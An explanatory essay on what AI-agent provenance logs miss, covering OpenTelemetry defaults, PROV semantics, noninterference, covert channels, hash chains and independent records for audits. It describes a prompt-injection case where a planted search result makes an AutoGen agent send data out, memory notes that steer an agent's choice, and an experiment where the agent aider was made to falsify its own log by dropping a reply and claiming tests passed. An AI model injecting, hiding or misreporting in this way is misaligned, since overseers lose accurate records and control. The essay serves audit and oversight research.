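# What provenance logs miss when AI agents are influenced through unrecorded channels

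## Provenance records of AI agents and the influences they leave out

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text) that can use tools, such as a web search, a database or a payment system, and chooses its own steps towards a goal. The software around the model usually logs what happens. A provenance log records which inputs the agent received, which tools it called and which sources lay behind the result. Engineers use these logs to find faults and control costs. Auditors need them for the harder job of working out why an agent took an action, such as sending an email or placing an order.

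A provenance log can be accurate and still omit something that influenced the agent. The agent may have read a web page that it never cited. The software may have inserted a note from an earlier session, or another agent may have edited a file that this one opened. Training may have left a trait in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that no log of a single run would show. How much a log can prove about an action depends on how well it covers these influences.

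### The agent loop

A model on its own only turns text into text. The harness, the software that runs the agent, assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls that the model outputs, and usually writes the log. The model's context is all the text and other input it receives for one call. It normally opens with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The rest consists of descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history of the task so far.

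OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification for logging calls to AI models, gives a simple example. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model outputs a request to call a tool named get_weather, with "Paris" as the location. The harness runs the tool, adds the result ("rainy, 57°F") to the context and calls the model again. The input to this second call consists of the question, the tool request and the result, which the model uses to write a sentence about rain in Paris. Longer tasks repeat this loop many times, and the context grows with each turn unless the harness shortens it.

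The harness can record everything that enters and leaves the model, but nothing in the loop identifies which part of the input affected the output. Anyone can guess when the input is three short messages, but guessing is not much use when the context contains a dozen documents.

Some of the context may also be older than the task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep state between sessions. A stored preference can set the default values of a tool call without anyone noticing, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search that fills the context ranks it higher. An auditor can largely confine the inquiry to a single task if the agent starts without stored state, but otherwise also has to ask who wrote that state, when, and from what.

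### An invented purchasing decision

In an invented example, a company's purchasing agent chooses supplier C from four suppliers, A to D. Its provenance record lists the system prompt, the request, one price lookup and two web pages that the agent cited. The agent's context also held material that the record doesn't list, and two parts of the system had changed the week before.

| Item | In the context? | In the record? |
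|---|---|---|
| System prompt and request | Yes | Yes |
| Result of one price lookup | Yes | Yes |
| Two web pages that the agent cited | Yes | Yes |
| Eight web pages that the agent did not cite | Yes | No |
| Memory note calling C trusted | Yes | No |
| Team notes file, which another user's agent had edited | Yes | No |
| Tool description, new since last week | Yes | No |
| Model version, new since last week | No: it is what reads the context | No |

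Someone at the company now has to judge whether the record accounts for the choice of C, which requires a definition of influence. A workable, counterfactual definition is that an input influenced an action if changing or removing the input would have changed the action or its probability. An unrecorded channel is any route by which something influences the agent without the record showing the item, its origin or its effect. The uncited pages, the memory note, the notes file, the new tool description and the new model could each have influenced the choice in this way, but it is also possible that none of them did and that the agent chose C because it was the cheapest.

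### PROV and PROV-AGENT

The idea of recording where something came from is much older than AI agents, and the standard vocabulary for it dates from 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) data model, describes provenance as information about what and who took part in producing something, which others can use to assess its quality or trustworthiness.

PROV has three kinds of node, and the documentation of prov, a Python library for writing such records, quotes the standard's definitions of them. An entity is a thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file or a dataset. An activity, such as running a program, happens over time and works on or with entities. An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for an activity or for the existence of an entity. PROV's "agent" is therefore broader than "AI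 agent", and in the supplier case it would also include the buyer and the company.

Relations connect the nodes. The price lookup is an activity that *used* a query and *generated* a price list. The next model call is another activity, which used the price list and generated an order to C. If the order repeats C's price from the list, the order was also *derived* from the list. Derivation is a stronger claim than use because it is about content. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, reserves the term for cases where the new content comes from transforming the old, and adds that the transformation may still be incorrect. According to a summary by Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, PROV also has a relation named "influence". A record-keeper can assert that relation without testing anything, so it is not the same as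 influence under the counterfactual definition above.

These relations distinguish a provenance record from a plain log. A plain log might put the lookup, its arguments and its result on one line, while a PROV-style graph makes the lookup and its result separate nodes, so a later decision can link to the result alone.

PROV has no built-in category for prompts or model responses. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), a provenance model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, extends it to record prompts, responses and decisions, and links these to the wider workflow and its outputs. Its software collects the data in near real time, partly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and external tools. *PROV-AGENT* is designed for scientific workflows, where one agent's mistake can spread because its output becomes another agent's input. The evaluation covered edge devices, cloud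 machines and supercomputers.

A richer vocabulary lets the harness record more kinds of information, but someone still has to supply that information. If the purchasing agent's record stored each prompt as a single block, it would contain the sentence calling C trusted word for word, but it wouldn't show that the sentence came from memory and not from the buyer.

### What OpenTelemetry captures by default

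Much of the data companies hold about their agents is operational telemetry, often in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises such data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the telemetry of a coding assistant, VS Code Copilot. One span covers the whole agent invocation, with a separate span beneath it for each model call and each tool call. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can also export telemetry in this format.

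The specification gives each field a requirement level, which affects what an auditor is likely to find. For a model call, only the operation name and the provider are strictly required. Other metadata is recommended or conditional. The content of the exchange is "Opt-In", which means it is recorded only if someone has turned that on.

| Operation | Ordinary metadata | Opt-in only |
|---|---|---|
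| Model call | Operation, provider, model name, settings, token counts | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Operation, tool name, tool description and call identifier if available | Arguments, result |
| Retrieval (a search of a document store or similar) | Operation, identifier of the data source where applicable | Query text, list of documents found |

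Models read and write text in word fragments called tokens. An input's token count helps an auditor a little. If a record lists only four short items for an input of 60,000 tokens, it must be missing something, though the count doesn't show what.

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and outputs by default because they are often large and often sensitive, so storing them costs money and may break privacy rules. A developer who wants the content can write it onto the spans, which suits testing environments, or store it separately and put a reference on the span, which the specification recommends for production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data. Even then, the stored text may differ from what the model received. Instrumentation, the code that produces the spans, may let users filter or shorten the input messages. It may also let a developer's own code alter them first, in which case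 the span should hold the altered version. An auditor who has the input messages still needs to check how the instrumentation was configured to capture them.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives two useful measures of what a log misses. Action coverage rate is the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. In the paper's example, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, so the action is covered but nobody can reconstruct it. A default OpenTelemetry tool span has much the same gap. It would show that the purchasing agent looked up prices and how long this took, but not whether the lookup returned a price for C, or prices for only two of the four suppliers.

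Retrieval has its own type of span. Recording the retrieved documents is opt-in. Under the specification, the record of each document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it need not include the document's text.

The edition of the conventions that set out these levels named eight operations, including chat, retrieval and tool execution, but none for memory. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the vendor TrueFoundry, found memory operations among the definitions there in August. Content capture was still opt-in, and the conventions still had "Development" status, with no official release.

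Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation for a monitoring product that accepts the new spans, describes what they can record. They cover creating, updating, deleting and searching memory records, with fields for the store, the record and the search query. The text of the record goes in a separate field. If the application leaves that field out, Latitude still registers the change but displays "Content not captured". For the purchasing agent, Latitude would then show that someone wrote to the note on C last month, but not what the note said before or after.

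Defining a record type in a specification also doesn't guarantee that it will be logged. Each agent framework (a toolkit on which developers build harnesses) needs its own instrumentation code. As OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains, this means finding places in the framework to attach the code, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and repairing it as the framework changes. The work takes so much time that the project has been trying out a team of AI agents for it, with engineers reviewing their plans and code. Until someone instruments a framework, its traces lack the relevant spans. A reader therefore can't tell from a missing memory span alone whether the agent read no memory or nobody wrote the code to log it.

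### Declared, logged and inferred links

Even if the company had switched everything on and the record showed every item in the agent's context, it would still matter how each link in the record got there. Wang and colleagues sort links by origin, which explains much about what conclusions a provenance record can support.

A declared link is one that the agent itself reports. The two citations in the supplier case are declared links because the agent wrote that it based its choice on these pages. Wang and colleagues rate this origin as the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it did not use and can act on a memory item it never mentions. They put the agent's stated reasoning in the same class. The model generates that reasoning by the same process as the answer, so the reasoning is not a direct observation of the process.

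A logged link is one that the harness records as it happens, for instance that the price lookup returned a certain list. (Wang and colleagues call these links "instrumented".) "Used" and "generated" links are always logged, and anyone with the log can look them up. The harness can also log a cause in one situation, which is when it starts an agent whenever an email arrives. It can then record that the email triggered the run, because the run would not have happened without the email.

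Inferred links are worked out afterwards, by judgement or by running the agent again. They can describe two relations that are easily confused. A reviewer can tell whether a page *supports* the choice of C by reading it, but whether the page *influenced* the choice depends on what the agent would have done otherwise, which reading can't establish. Wang and colleagues separate the two because a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Both cited pages might strongly support C, yet the memory note might still have determined the choice.

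A single graph usually mixes links of all these origins. Wang and colleagues argue against giving such a graph one overall accuracy score, because it mixes a transcript of events with somebody's opinion. That seems right, and it matters even more when a reader sees only a diagram in which all the arrows look alike.

### Why "used" is weaker than "influenced"

In PROV terms, a model call "used" every item in its context. For the supplier case, a full log would contain about fifteen "used" links: the system prompt, the request, the price list, ten web pages, the memory note, the notes file and the tool description. The log would record a page that changed the decision in the same way as a page that made no difference.

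The claim of influence is more demanding. Because a language model's output can vary from run to run, the claim concerns probabilities:

P(agent picks C | full context) ≠ P(agent picks C | context without the memory note)

Nian and colleagues write that a trace records "what each step did, but not what it relied on". A log of one run contains one context and one outcome, so it cannot show influence, which requires a comparison with a run that never took place. Wang and colleagues therefore class this kind of dependence as always inferred, and list replaying the run, removing inputs, injecting faults and tracking the flow of information as ways to establish it. Opening the notes file just before choosing C proves only that the agent opened the file first, so their scheme does not include sequence among its relations.

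"Used" links are still useful for ruling things out. If the list of what entered the context is complete, a page missing from the list cannot have influenced the agent through the context. In the survey's terms, use over-approximates dependence, meaning that the list contains every item that mattered and some that did not. This reasoning covers only dependence on items with content, such as documents and messages, so it cannot be used to determine whether last week's change of model altered the choice. It also fails if the harness leaves an item off the list. The harness's own log cannot expose that omission, which is a reason to have a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events.

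The purchasing agent's record has declared links to the two pages the agent cited, and logged links to the system prompt, the request and the price lookup. It has no inferred links. Nobody has rerun the agent without the memory note, so the company can't yet tell whether the agent would have chosen C anyway.

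## Deciding what a complete record would have to show

People who call an agent's record complete can mean three things. Under an action standard, the record contains everything the agent did, such as its searches, messages and orders. An input standard requires the record to contain everything the model received before each of those actions. An influence standard requires it to show which inputs and conditions affected what the agent did.

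The purchasing agent's record contains the order to supplier C, so it meets the action standard if only orders count. If opening a web page also counts, the record probably fails, because the agent must have obtained the eight uncited pages somehow. It fails the input standard because the memory note, the notes file and the new tool description are missing.

The company could fix both faults by logging more. An auditor with some independent evidence of what happened could then check the fuller log against that one purchase. The influence standard is harder to meet, for a reason computer security researchers encountered decades ago when they tried to define what it means for a secret to have no effect on what the public sees.

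### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed a definition of noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's commands have no effect on what the second group sees.

They made this exact by treating the system as a machine that moves from state to state as users give it commands. What each user sees depends on the current state. Let w be a history, meaning a sequence of commands with the user who gave each one. Let ⟦w⟧ᵤ be what user u sees after that history, and let P_G(w) be the same history with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

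⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P_G(w)⟧ᵤ for every history w and every user u in G′

In one example, the commands create, write, modify or delete a file. If these commands don't interfere with u, they never change what u reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will keep reporting to u that it doesn't exist, even after someone has created it.

In the supplier case, G could be everyone who can write to the agent's memory, and u could be the buyer who sees the order. Noninterference would mean that the buyer would see the same order if all the memory writes were deleted. Goguen and Meseguer's definition is best known as a way to keep secrets in, but the same mathematics covers the company's worry about unwanted material getting into a decision. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) credits the computer scientist Biba with observing that integrity, which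 keeps information from arriving from the wrong sources, mirrors confidentiality, which keeps it from reaching the wrong destinations.

An auditor needs to adjust the definition before using it. It covers every possible history, so it is a guarantee about the whole system, but an auditor looking into one purchase only needs to know whether the two sides differ for the history that occurred. The memory note may have made no difference to this order even if other notes could affect other orders. Goguen and Meseguer's machine is also deterministic, so for an agent the auditor has to compare probabilities, as in the counterfactual definition of influence.

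The definition deletes all of a group's commands together, and that detail is worth keeping. Suppose the agent's memory held two notes calling C trusted, and either alone would have settled the choice. Deleting one note would change nothing because the other would still be there, so testing one note at a time would find no influence. Deleting both would change the order.

"Noninterference" now has several related definitions. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the specifications for a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that complicate what each one guarantees. A vendor that claims noninterference for an agent should therefore say which definition it means.

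### Two agents with the same log

Suppose the company runs two purchasing agents built on different models. Both receive exactly the same context, including the note that calls C trusted, and both order from C. The harness logs all input and output text but nothing about the models, so the two logs are identical.

| | Order with the memory note | Order without the memory note |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | C | A |
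| Agent 2 | C | C |

The note influenced the first agent but not the second, which would have picked C anyway. The logs cover only the middle column, which is what actually happened. Anyone judging from the logs alone whether the note mattered has to reach the same verdict for both agents, and will be wrong about one. Logging the text in more detail wouldn't help, because the extra detail would also be the same in both logs. Adding a model version would make the logs differ, but it wouldn't show which agent relies on the note.

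*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example with the same structure. The policy is that a system's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. One system unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, and it satisfies the policy because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Another system always outputs the secret, which violates the policy. If the secret is 1 and each system prints 1, nobody can tell from the two printouts which system violates the policy.

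Clarkson and Schneider use such cases to separate two kinds of requirement. A trace is the sequence of states in one execution of a system. A trace property is a requirement that each execution meets or breaks by itself, such as a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. A full log of a run is enough to show whether it broke that rule. If T is the set of all executions the system could produce and P is the set of acceptable ones, the system satisfies the property when T ⊆ P.

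A hyperproperty is a requirement on the set T as a whole. Average response time is an everyday example. A limit on the average within each execution is a trace property, but a limit on the average across all executions is a hyperproperty, since whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Noninterference is also a hyperproperty. Apart from a condition that the system be deterministic, their version reads:

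for every t in T there is a t′ in T such that t′ contains no inputs from G, and everyone else's inputs and outputs are the same in t and t′

An auditor who has only t can't check this, because the verdict on t depends on whether the system could also produce t′.

Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty, and they believe that information flow is "intrinsically tied to correlations between (not within) executions". They don't claim a proof, because no definition of an information-flow policy is universally accepted. An auditor who adopts the counterfactual definition of influence doesn't need to settle that question, since that definition already compares runs. Better logging can meet the action and input standards, which concern a single run, but the influence standard concerns a relation between runs, and the practical way to test it is to rerun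 the agent with the input changed.

### The case for a complete record

There is still a good argument that a record can be complete, at least for one call to the model. The output of a call depends on the model's weights (with the code that runs them), the context, the sampling and the numerical conditions. Sampling is the step in which software picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes, and it includes any random numbers drawn along the way. The numerical conditions are details of the arithmetic, such as the order in which a chip adds numbers, which can vary on shared servers and occasionally tip a close choice between tokens. In short:

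output = f(weights, context, sampling, numerical conditions)

The model has no other source of information. Its training, the person who wrote the memory note and the supplier who edited a web page can all affect the output, but only by changing something on the right-hand side. A record of everything on that side is therefore complete for that call.

I find it hard to fault this as far as it goes.

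The argument replaces an open-ended search for influences with a short list of things to capture. Like a complete list of "used" links, this list lets an auditor rule things out, but it also covers changes of model. It makes exact replay possible too, so anyone with every item on the list can remove the memory note from the context and compute what the model would have produced without it. The two agents above had identical logs only because the harness recorded nothing about the models. With both sets of weights, an auditor could compute the outcomes that never happened. This would still take a second run, but the record would contain everything needed to perform it.

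The argument for one call also applies to a whole task. If the record also includes the harness's code, its settings, and every tool result, an auditor can follow the chain of contexts from the buyer's request to the order.

### What a full capture leaves open

Some items will usually be missing. A company that rents a model from a provider doesn't normally have the weights. At best it can record a version name, which helps only if that name always refers to the same weights. It may also have no way to record the numerical conditions.

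Software that validates provenance records won't necessarily find the gaps. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) explains that a "valid" record under the PROV standard is one that describes a consistent history. A validator would reject a record in which the agent used a price list before anything had generated it, but would accept one that left out eight web pages, as long as the remaining statements were consistent.

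A record can also contain an item without its origin. The model's output on a given call depends on the words in its context, so a note calling C trusted has the same effect whether the buyer typed it or C's sales department planted it, provided the context is otherwise identical. A record can therefore be complete for the call under the formula and still omit the note's author. The company needs to know who wrote the note to tell whether the agent followed its user's preference or an outsider steered it.

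Even if a record shows every item and its origin, the effect of each item remains unknown until someone tests it. A cautious record-keeper might therefore list the whole context as the cause of the order. Like a full set of "used" links, that list would include whatever in the context mattered, but it would give an investigator very little to work with. The purchasing agent's context held sixteen items, so the set that made a difference could be any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, including none, and the list would be the same in every case.

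The problem grows as the agent works, because each output becomes part of the next context and carries over all its possible causes. After a few turns, every action appears to depend on almost everything before it. Security researchers call a similar effect label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers describe it in systems that label data by sensitivity while a program runs. The labels tend only to rise, so results end up with labels too restrictive for their intended use. Goguen and Meseguer made a related complaint about methods that chain together every potential information flow, because users had to analyse many cases that could never occur.

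*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) raises the same objection for AI agents. A rule that flags every path from a web-scraping tool to a report-writing tool will catch an attack that uses that path, but it will also flag ordinary research in which nothing harmful reached the report.

Some causes lie outside whatever boundary the record-keeper has chosen. The weights determine how the model responds to C's name, but a record of them doesn't show which training data made it respond that way. A logged price list with two suppliers doesn't show why the database lacked the other two. Goguen and Meseguer drew such a boundary openly. They noted that users could presumably get information by means outside the system, and did not try to describe those means. McLean argued in *Security Models and Information Flow* that a proper treatment of causes has to count programs as inputs to a system.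 For an agent, those inputs would include the weights and the harness's code, and the investigator could then ask what produced them.

PROV's designers had to set an arbitrary limit to stop this regress. Under their rules, software can infer that some activity generated any entity declared in a record. If the software then declared that activity and the things that started it, it could keep inferring earlier ones forever, which Cheney and colleagues call "an unbounded chain into the past". The standard therefore applies the inference only to items that the record explicitly declares. A company that claims its record is complete must similarly choose where the record begins and state that starting point.

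### Explicit and implicit flows

Some influences leave visible content in an action and others don't. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning drew this distinction for ordinary programs, and *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* repeats two of her examples. In an explicit flow, a program copies a secret number into a public variable. In an implicit flow, the program sets the public variable to 0 if the secret is even and to 1 if it is odd. No instruction copies the secret, but anyone who reads the public variable learns the secret's last bit.

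Sabelfeld and Myers discuss a version that is harder to catch. The public variable starts at 0, and the program changes it to 1 only if the secret is odd. If the secret is even, the variable stays at 0, and an observer who sees this learns that the secret is even. A monitor that checks each change as it happens would miss this because there is no change to check. Similarly, an agent with a memory note that supplier A is unreliable might not look up A's price. The note would have influenced the choice by preventing a lookup, and an event log has no entry for a lookup that didn't happen.

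For ordinary programs, a tool can remedy this by analysing the code before it runs. It examines both branches of each condition and marks everything that either could change as dependent on the condition. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that this can be more accurate than monitoring, because a monitor covers only one execution. The method doesn't work for a language model because, as Cai and colleagues observe, the model's "branching" happens inside its weights, so there is no written condition to inspect.

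Cai and colleagues adapt Denning's distinction to agents. A flow is explicit if fragments of the source appear in the result, possibly reworded, and implicit if the source controls the agent's decision without its content appearing in the result. They illustrate implicit flow with an agent built on Microsoft's AutoGen framework. The agent searches the web for instructions and then normally runs code. An attacker plants a search result containing an instruction to send all results to an outside address first, and the agent calls a tool that sends the data out instead of running the code.

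The example is imperfect because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the tool call, where a simple text comparison would find it. The switch from one tool to another leaves no such trace. The order to supplier C is a better illustration. It names C, but the price list does too, so a reviewer who compared the texts would have no particular reason to suspect the memory note.

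### The confinement problem

Implicit flows are one of many ways information can travel without anyone sending it openly. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service program and wants to stop the program from passing the data to the program's owner. An auditor of an agent is usually more worried about information getting in than getting out, but the auditor and the customer both have to find all the channels.

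Lampson sorted these channels into three groups. Storage channels include files and file locks. If a system refuses to open a file that is already in use, the service can signal one bit by opening the file or leaving it closed, without changing its contents. Another program can read that bit by trying to open the file. Legitimate channels include the bill for the service, which has to reach the owner and could have information encoded in it. Covert channels use something never meant to carry information, such as how heavily the service loads the computer, which another program can detect as a slowdown.

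Sabelfeld and Myers add channels including whether a program finishes, how long it takes and how often it produces each output. Timing could affect an agent too. If a price lookup is slow and the harness stops waiting for it, the agent may choose without that price, and a log that records only text wouldn't show why the price was missing.

Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his examples only as all the ones he had been able to think of. Someone auditing an agent for unrecorded channels can't do much more than that. One of his conditions for confinement helps explain why the argument about a single model call is so strong. A confined program must not keep information from one call to the next. A single model call meets that condition, but the agent as a whole doesn't, because the harness saves notes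 and files and puts them into later contexts.

Blocking every channel can take a lot of work, so Lampson suggested limiting their capacity instead for customers who could accept some leakage. For example, restricting the bill's format could cut the information it carries to a few bits or tens of bits, although getting to zero would take much more effort.

The purchasing agent's choice among four suppliers can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, the same as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. It carries the full 2 bits only if all four choices are equally likely. If the agent picks C 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, the average falls to about 1.36 bits. Ten orders could carry up to 20 bits, and a free-text comment attached to an order could carry far more, so a company worried about leaks might remove the comment field first.

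A channel with a small capacity can still carry a harmful influence, because switching a contract from A to C takes very little information, whatever the contract is worth. The small capacity also limits investigators, who can't tell from an order with four possible values which of 65,536 combinations of inputs produced it. No one can establish just by reading ordinary traffic that it contains no hidden message.

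### What a missing link means in PROV

These limits affect how an auditor should read a provenance graph. If the purchasing agent's record were in PROV format and had no link between the memory note and the order, then under the standard the missing link would not mean that the note played no part.

Cheney (2013), in *Semantics of the PROV Data Model*, translates a PROV record into logic as a set of statements joined by "and", each asserting that something existed, happened or stood in some relation. Leaving a statement out makes the record less informative but doesn't assert the opposite. Cheney's document is an explanatory note and offers this as one possible reading of PROV, but the binding standard is consistent with it. In the standard, Cheney and colleagues state that nobody should assume an entity's listed attributes are complete. They also state that if a record links an agent to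 an activity without naming a plan, PROV's term for the steps the agent meant to follow, then either no plan existed or one existed and the record doesn't identify it.

Recorded links also need careful interpretation. A PROV record may show that an activity used one thing and generated another, but this doesn't establish that the second came from the first. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. They note that the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint, and they leave it to the record-keeper to determine when a derivation exists.

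PROV's "influence" relation is the easiest to misread. Cheney and colleagues' rules let software infer from any "used" link that the activity "was influenced by" the thing it used. Applying this rule to a full log of the purchasing agent's last model call would produce sixteen untested statements of influence, one for each item in the context.

PROV can express some absences, such as a collection with no members. But none of the relations in Cheney's account can be used to state that a list of inputs is complete or that nothing else affected the result. A company that wants to claim either has to do so separately from the graph.

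## Checking the log against a record the harness did not write

To confirm a company's claim that its log is complete, an auditor needs a second account of the same events from someone else. Reading the log more closely isn't enough, because an entry that nobody wrote leaves no visible gap.

The auditor first identifies what the company is claiming and who wrote each record relevant to that claim. The auditor then obtains at least one record that the harness could not write or change, and compares it with the log. If something appears only in the outside record, the log omitted it. An entry that appears only in the log may be fabricated, or it may describe an event that the outside record doesn't cover.

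The right source for the second record depends on the claim being checked. For the purchasing agent's orders, it could be the payment system or supplier C's own order book. For what the agent read, it could be a logging proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model provider and copies everything sent in either direction. A second log from the same harness doesn't count, even if it uses another format and database.

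### Claims that an auditor can test

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what a claim must specify before anyone can check it: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must be able to obtain the records and must fix the rule before reaching any verdict. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events but doesn't name the records that would settle a particular claim.

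The claim "our log is complete" fails this test, but a more specific version could pass, such as "the harness's log contains every order the purchasing agent placed in March, with the supplier and amount, as the logging policy at the time required." The auditor would check this claim against the payment system's records, and one order missing from the log would disprove it.

Rewriting a claim in this way often narrows it. In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The testable version covers only emails with attachments sent in March under version 3 of a policy. That policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a person must have approved it before the email went out. One approval can cover a batch of documents. A customer who had read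 only the firm's original claim would probably have expected more.

Zhao allows three verdicts. A claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. The email example uses three records, each with a different writer: the agent's log, the authorization server's list of grants and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

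| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server shows prior approval | Complies |
| Second | The gateway delivered it and the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete list has no grant | Breaks the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no grant, and the server lost its records for that hour | Undecidable |
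| Fourth | The gateway shows it leaving the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has no entry for it and the server has no grant | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The second email contradicts the claim about March, regardless of what happened to the others. The confirmation in the chat window doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the policy requires a grant and the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. No surviving record shows a grant for the third email either, but Zhao warns against reporting a violation, since the grant may have been among the lost records. The auditor should report the loss separately as a record-keeping failure.

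### What hash chains and signatures protect

Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. These logs protect against a different problem from the one in the fourth email.

They rely on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing the text even slightly gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly find another text that produces the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. With H for the function, e for an entry and ‖ for joining two pieces of text:

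h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(e₂ ‖ h₁)
h₃ = H(e₃ ‖ h₂)

Suppose e₁ is the purchasing agent's price lookup, e₂ is its reading of the team notes file, and e₃ is the order to C. If someone later deletes e₂, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the stored h₃ no longer matches, because its calculation included h₂.

Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash after the deletion and hide the break. A digital signature stops outsiders from doing this, because the log's writer computes it with a private key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But a harness that holds the private key can sign the altered log again. The usual remedy is to give the latest hash to another party at regular intervals, so that a rewritten log won't match the hash that party holds.

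*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that does this with a public blockchain. The prototype groups events into batches, hashes each event, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, the Merkle root. To prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100, a company supplies about seven hashes and can keep the other 99 events private. The recorder hashes each batch's root Mₜ together with the previous result Rₜ₋₁ and publishes the new result, Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). In tests it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different people. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

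But if the harness never writes e₂, it computes the second hash from e₃ and h₁, and the chain is valid. The signature and the copy on the blockchain are valid too. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the harness assigns the numbers. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. Their recorder protects the events that reach it but can't guarantee that every event does.

Financial auditing standards distinguish *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened, from *completeness*, meaning that every event was recorded. A hash chain shows integrity, meaning that the entries are the ones originally written, but it doesn't establish occurrence or completeness.

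### The two-worlds proof

Zhao proves that a log written by the audited party cannot by itself support a claim that every action complied. The proof concerns a decision rule that returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Here the claim is that every email had a grant.

1. In world 1, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. The claim is true.
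2. In world 2, the agent sends *a*, *b* and *c*. Email *c* has no grant, and the agent's log omits it. The claim is false.
3. The log contains *a* and *b* in both worlds, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, which leaves "undecidable".

The argument doesn't depend on these particular emails. Any world in which the claim is true can be compared with one that adds a violating action the log omits. If that action changes no independent record, the evidence is the same in both worlds, so the rule can't return "supported" in either. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries are also the same.

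The purchasing company's two agents with identical logs posed a similar problem, but only a rerun could tell them apart. Here a second record is enough if every email must pass through the mail gateway, because the gateway's log will contain *c* in world 2 but not in world 1.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. This favors the company, and dropping the assumption would add possible worlds, which can't make support easier to reach. A more practical objection is that auditors rarely work with certainty. They take samples and ignore errors too small to matter, and Zhao leaves both practices aside. An auditor might reasonably accept less than proof, for instance after inspecting the harness's code and confirming that it is the code that ran. But the confidence would then come from the inspection, and more log entries or better signatures wouldn't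 add to it.

An auditor can sometimes finish early, because one authenticated exception is enough to contradict a claim. To support a claim, the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any violation. The conditions Zhao proves are necessary but not sufficient, and a gateway that the agent can bypass would not be enough.

Zhao's model covers actions such as sending an email, but the same reasoning applies to inputs. A log that omits the memory note about C looks just like the log of a run that had no such note, and a proxy's copy of the context would distinguish the two runs. The reasoning doesn't extend to influence, because even if the proxy and the harness both recorded the note and their records matched, the company still wouldn't know whether the note had changed the order.

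### How agent frameworks keep their records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a log written by something other than the framework itself, and found none. Thirteen kept no tamper-evident or audit-grade record. The other three kept append-only logs, but each framework wrote its own log, and one also computed the log's checksum. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other. Human reviewers rechecked other parts of the audit but not this finding.

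Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain would add by attaching one to the record of a coding agent called aider and then making aider falsify that record. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records.

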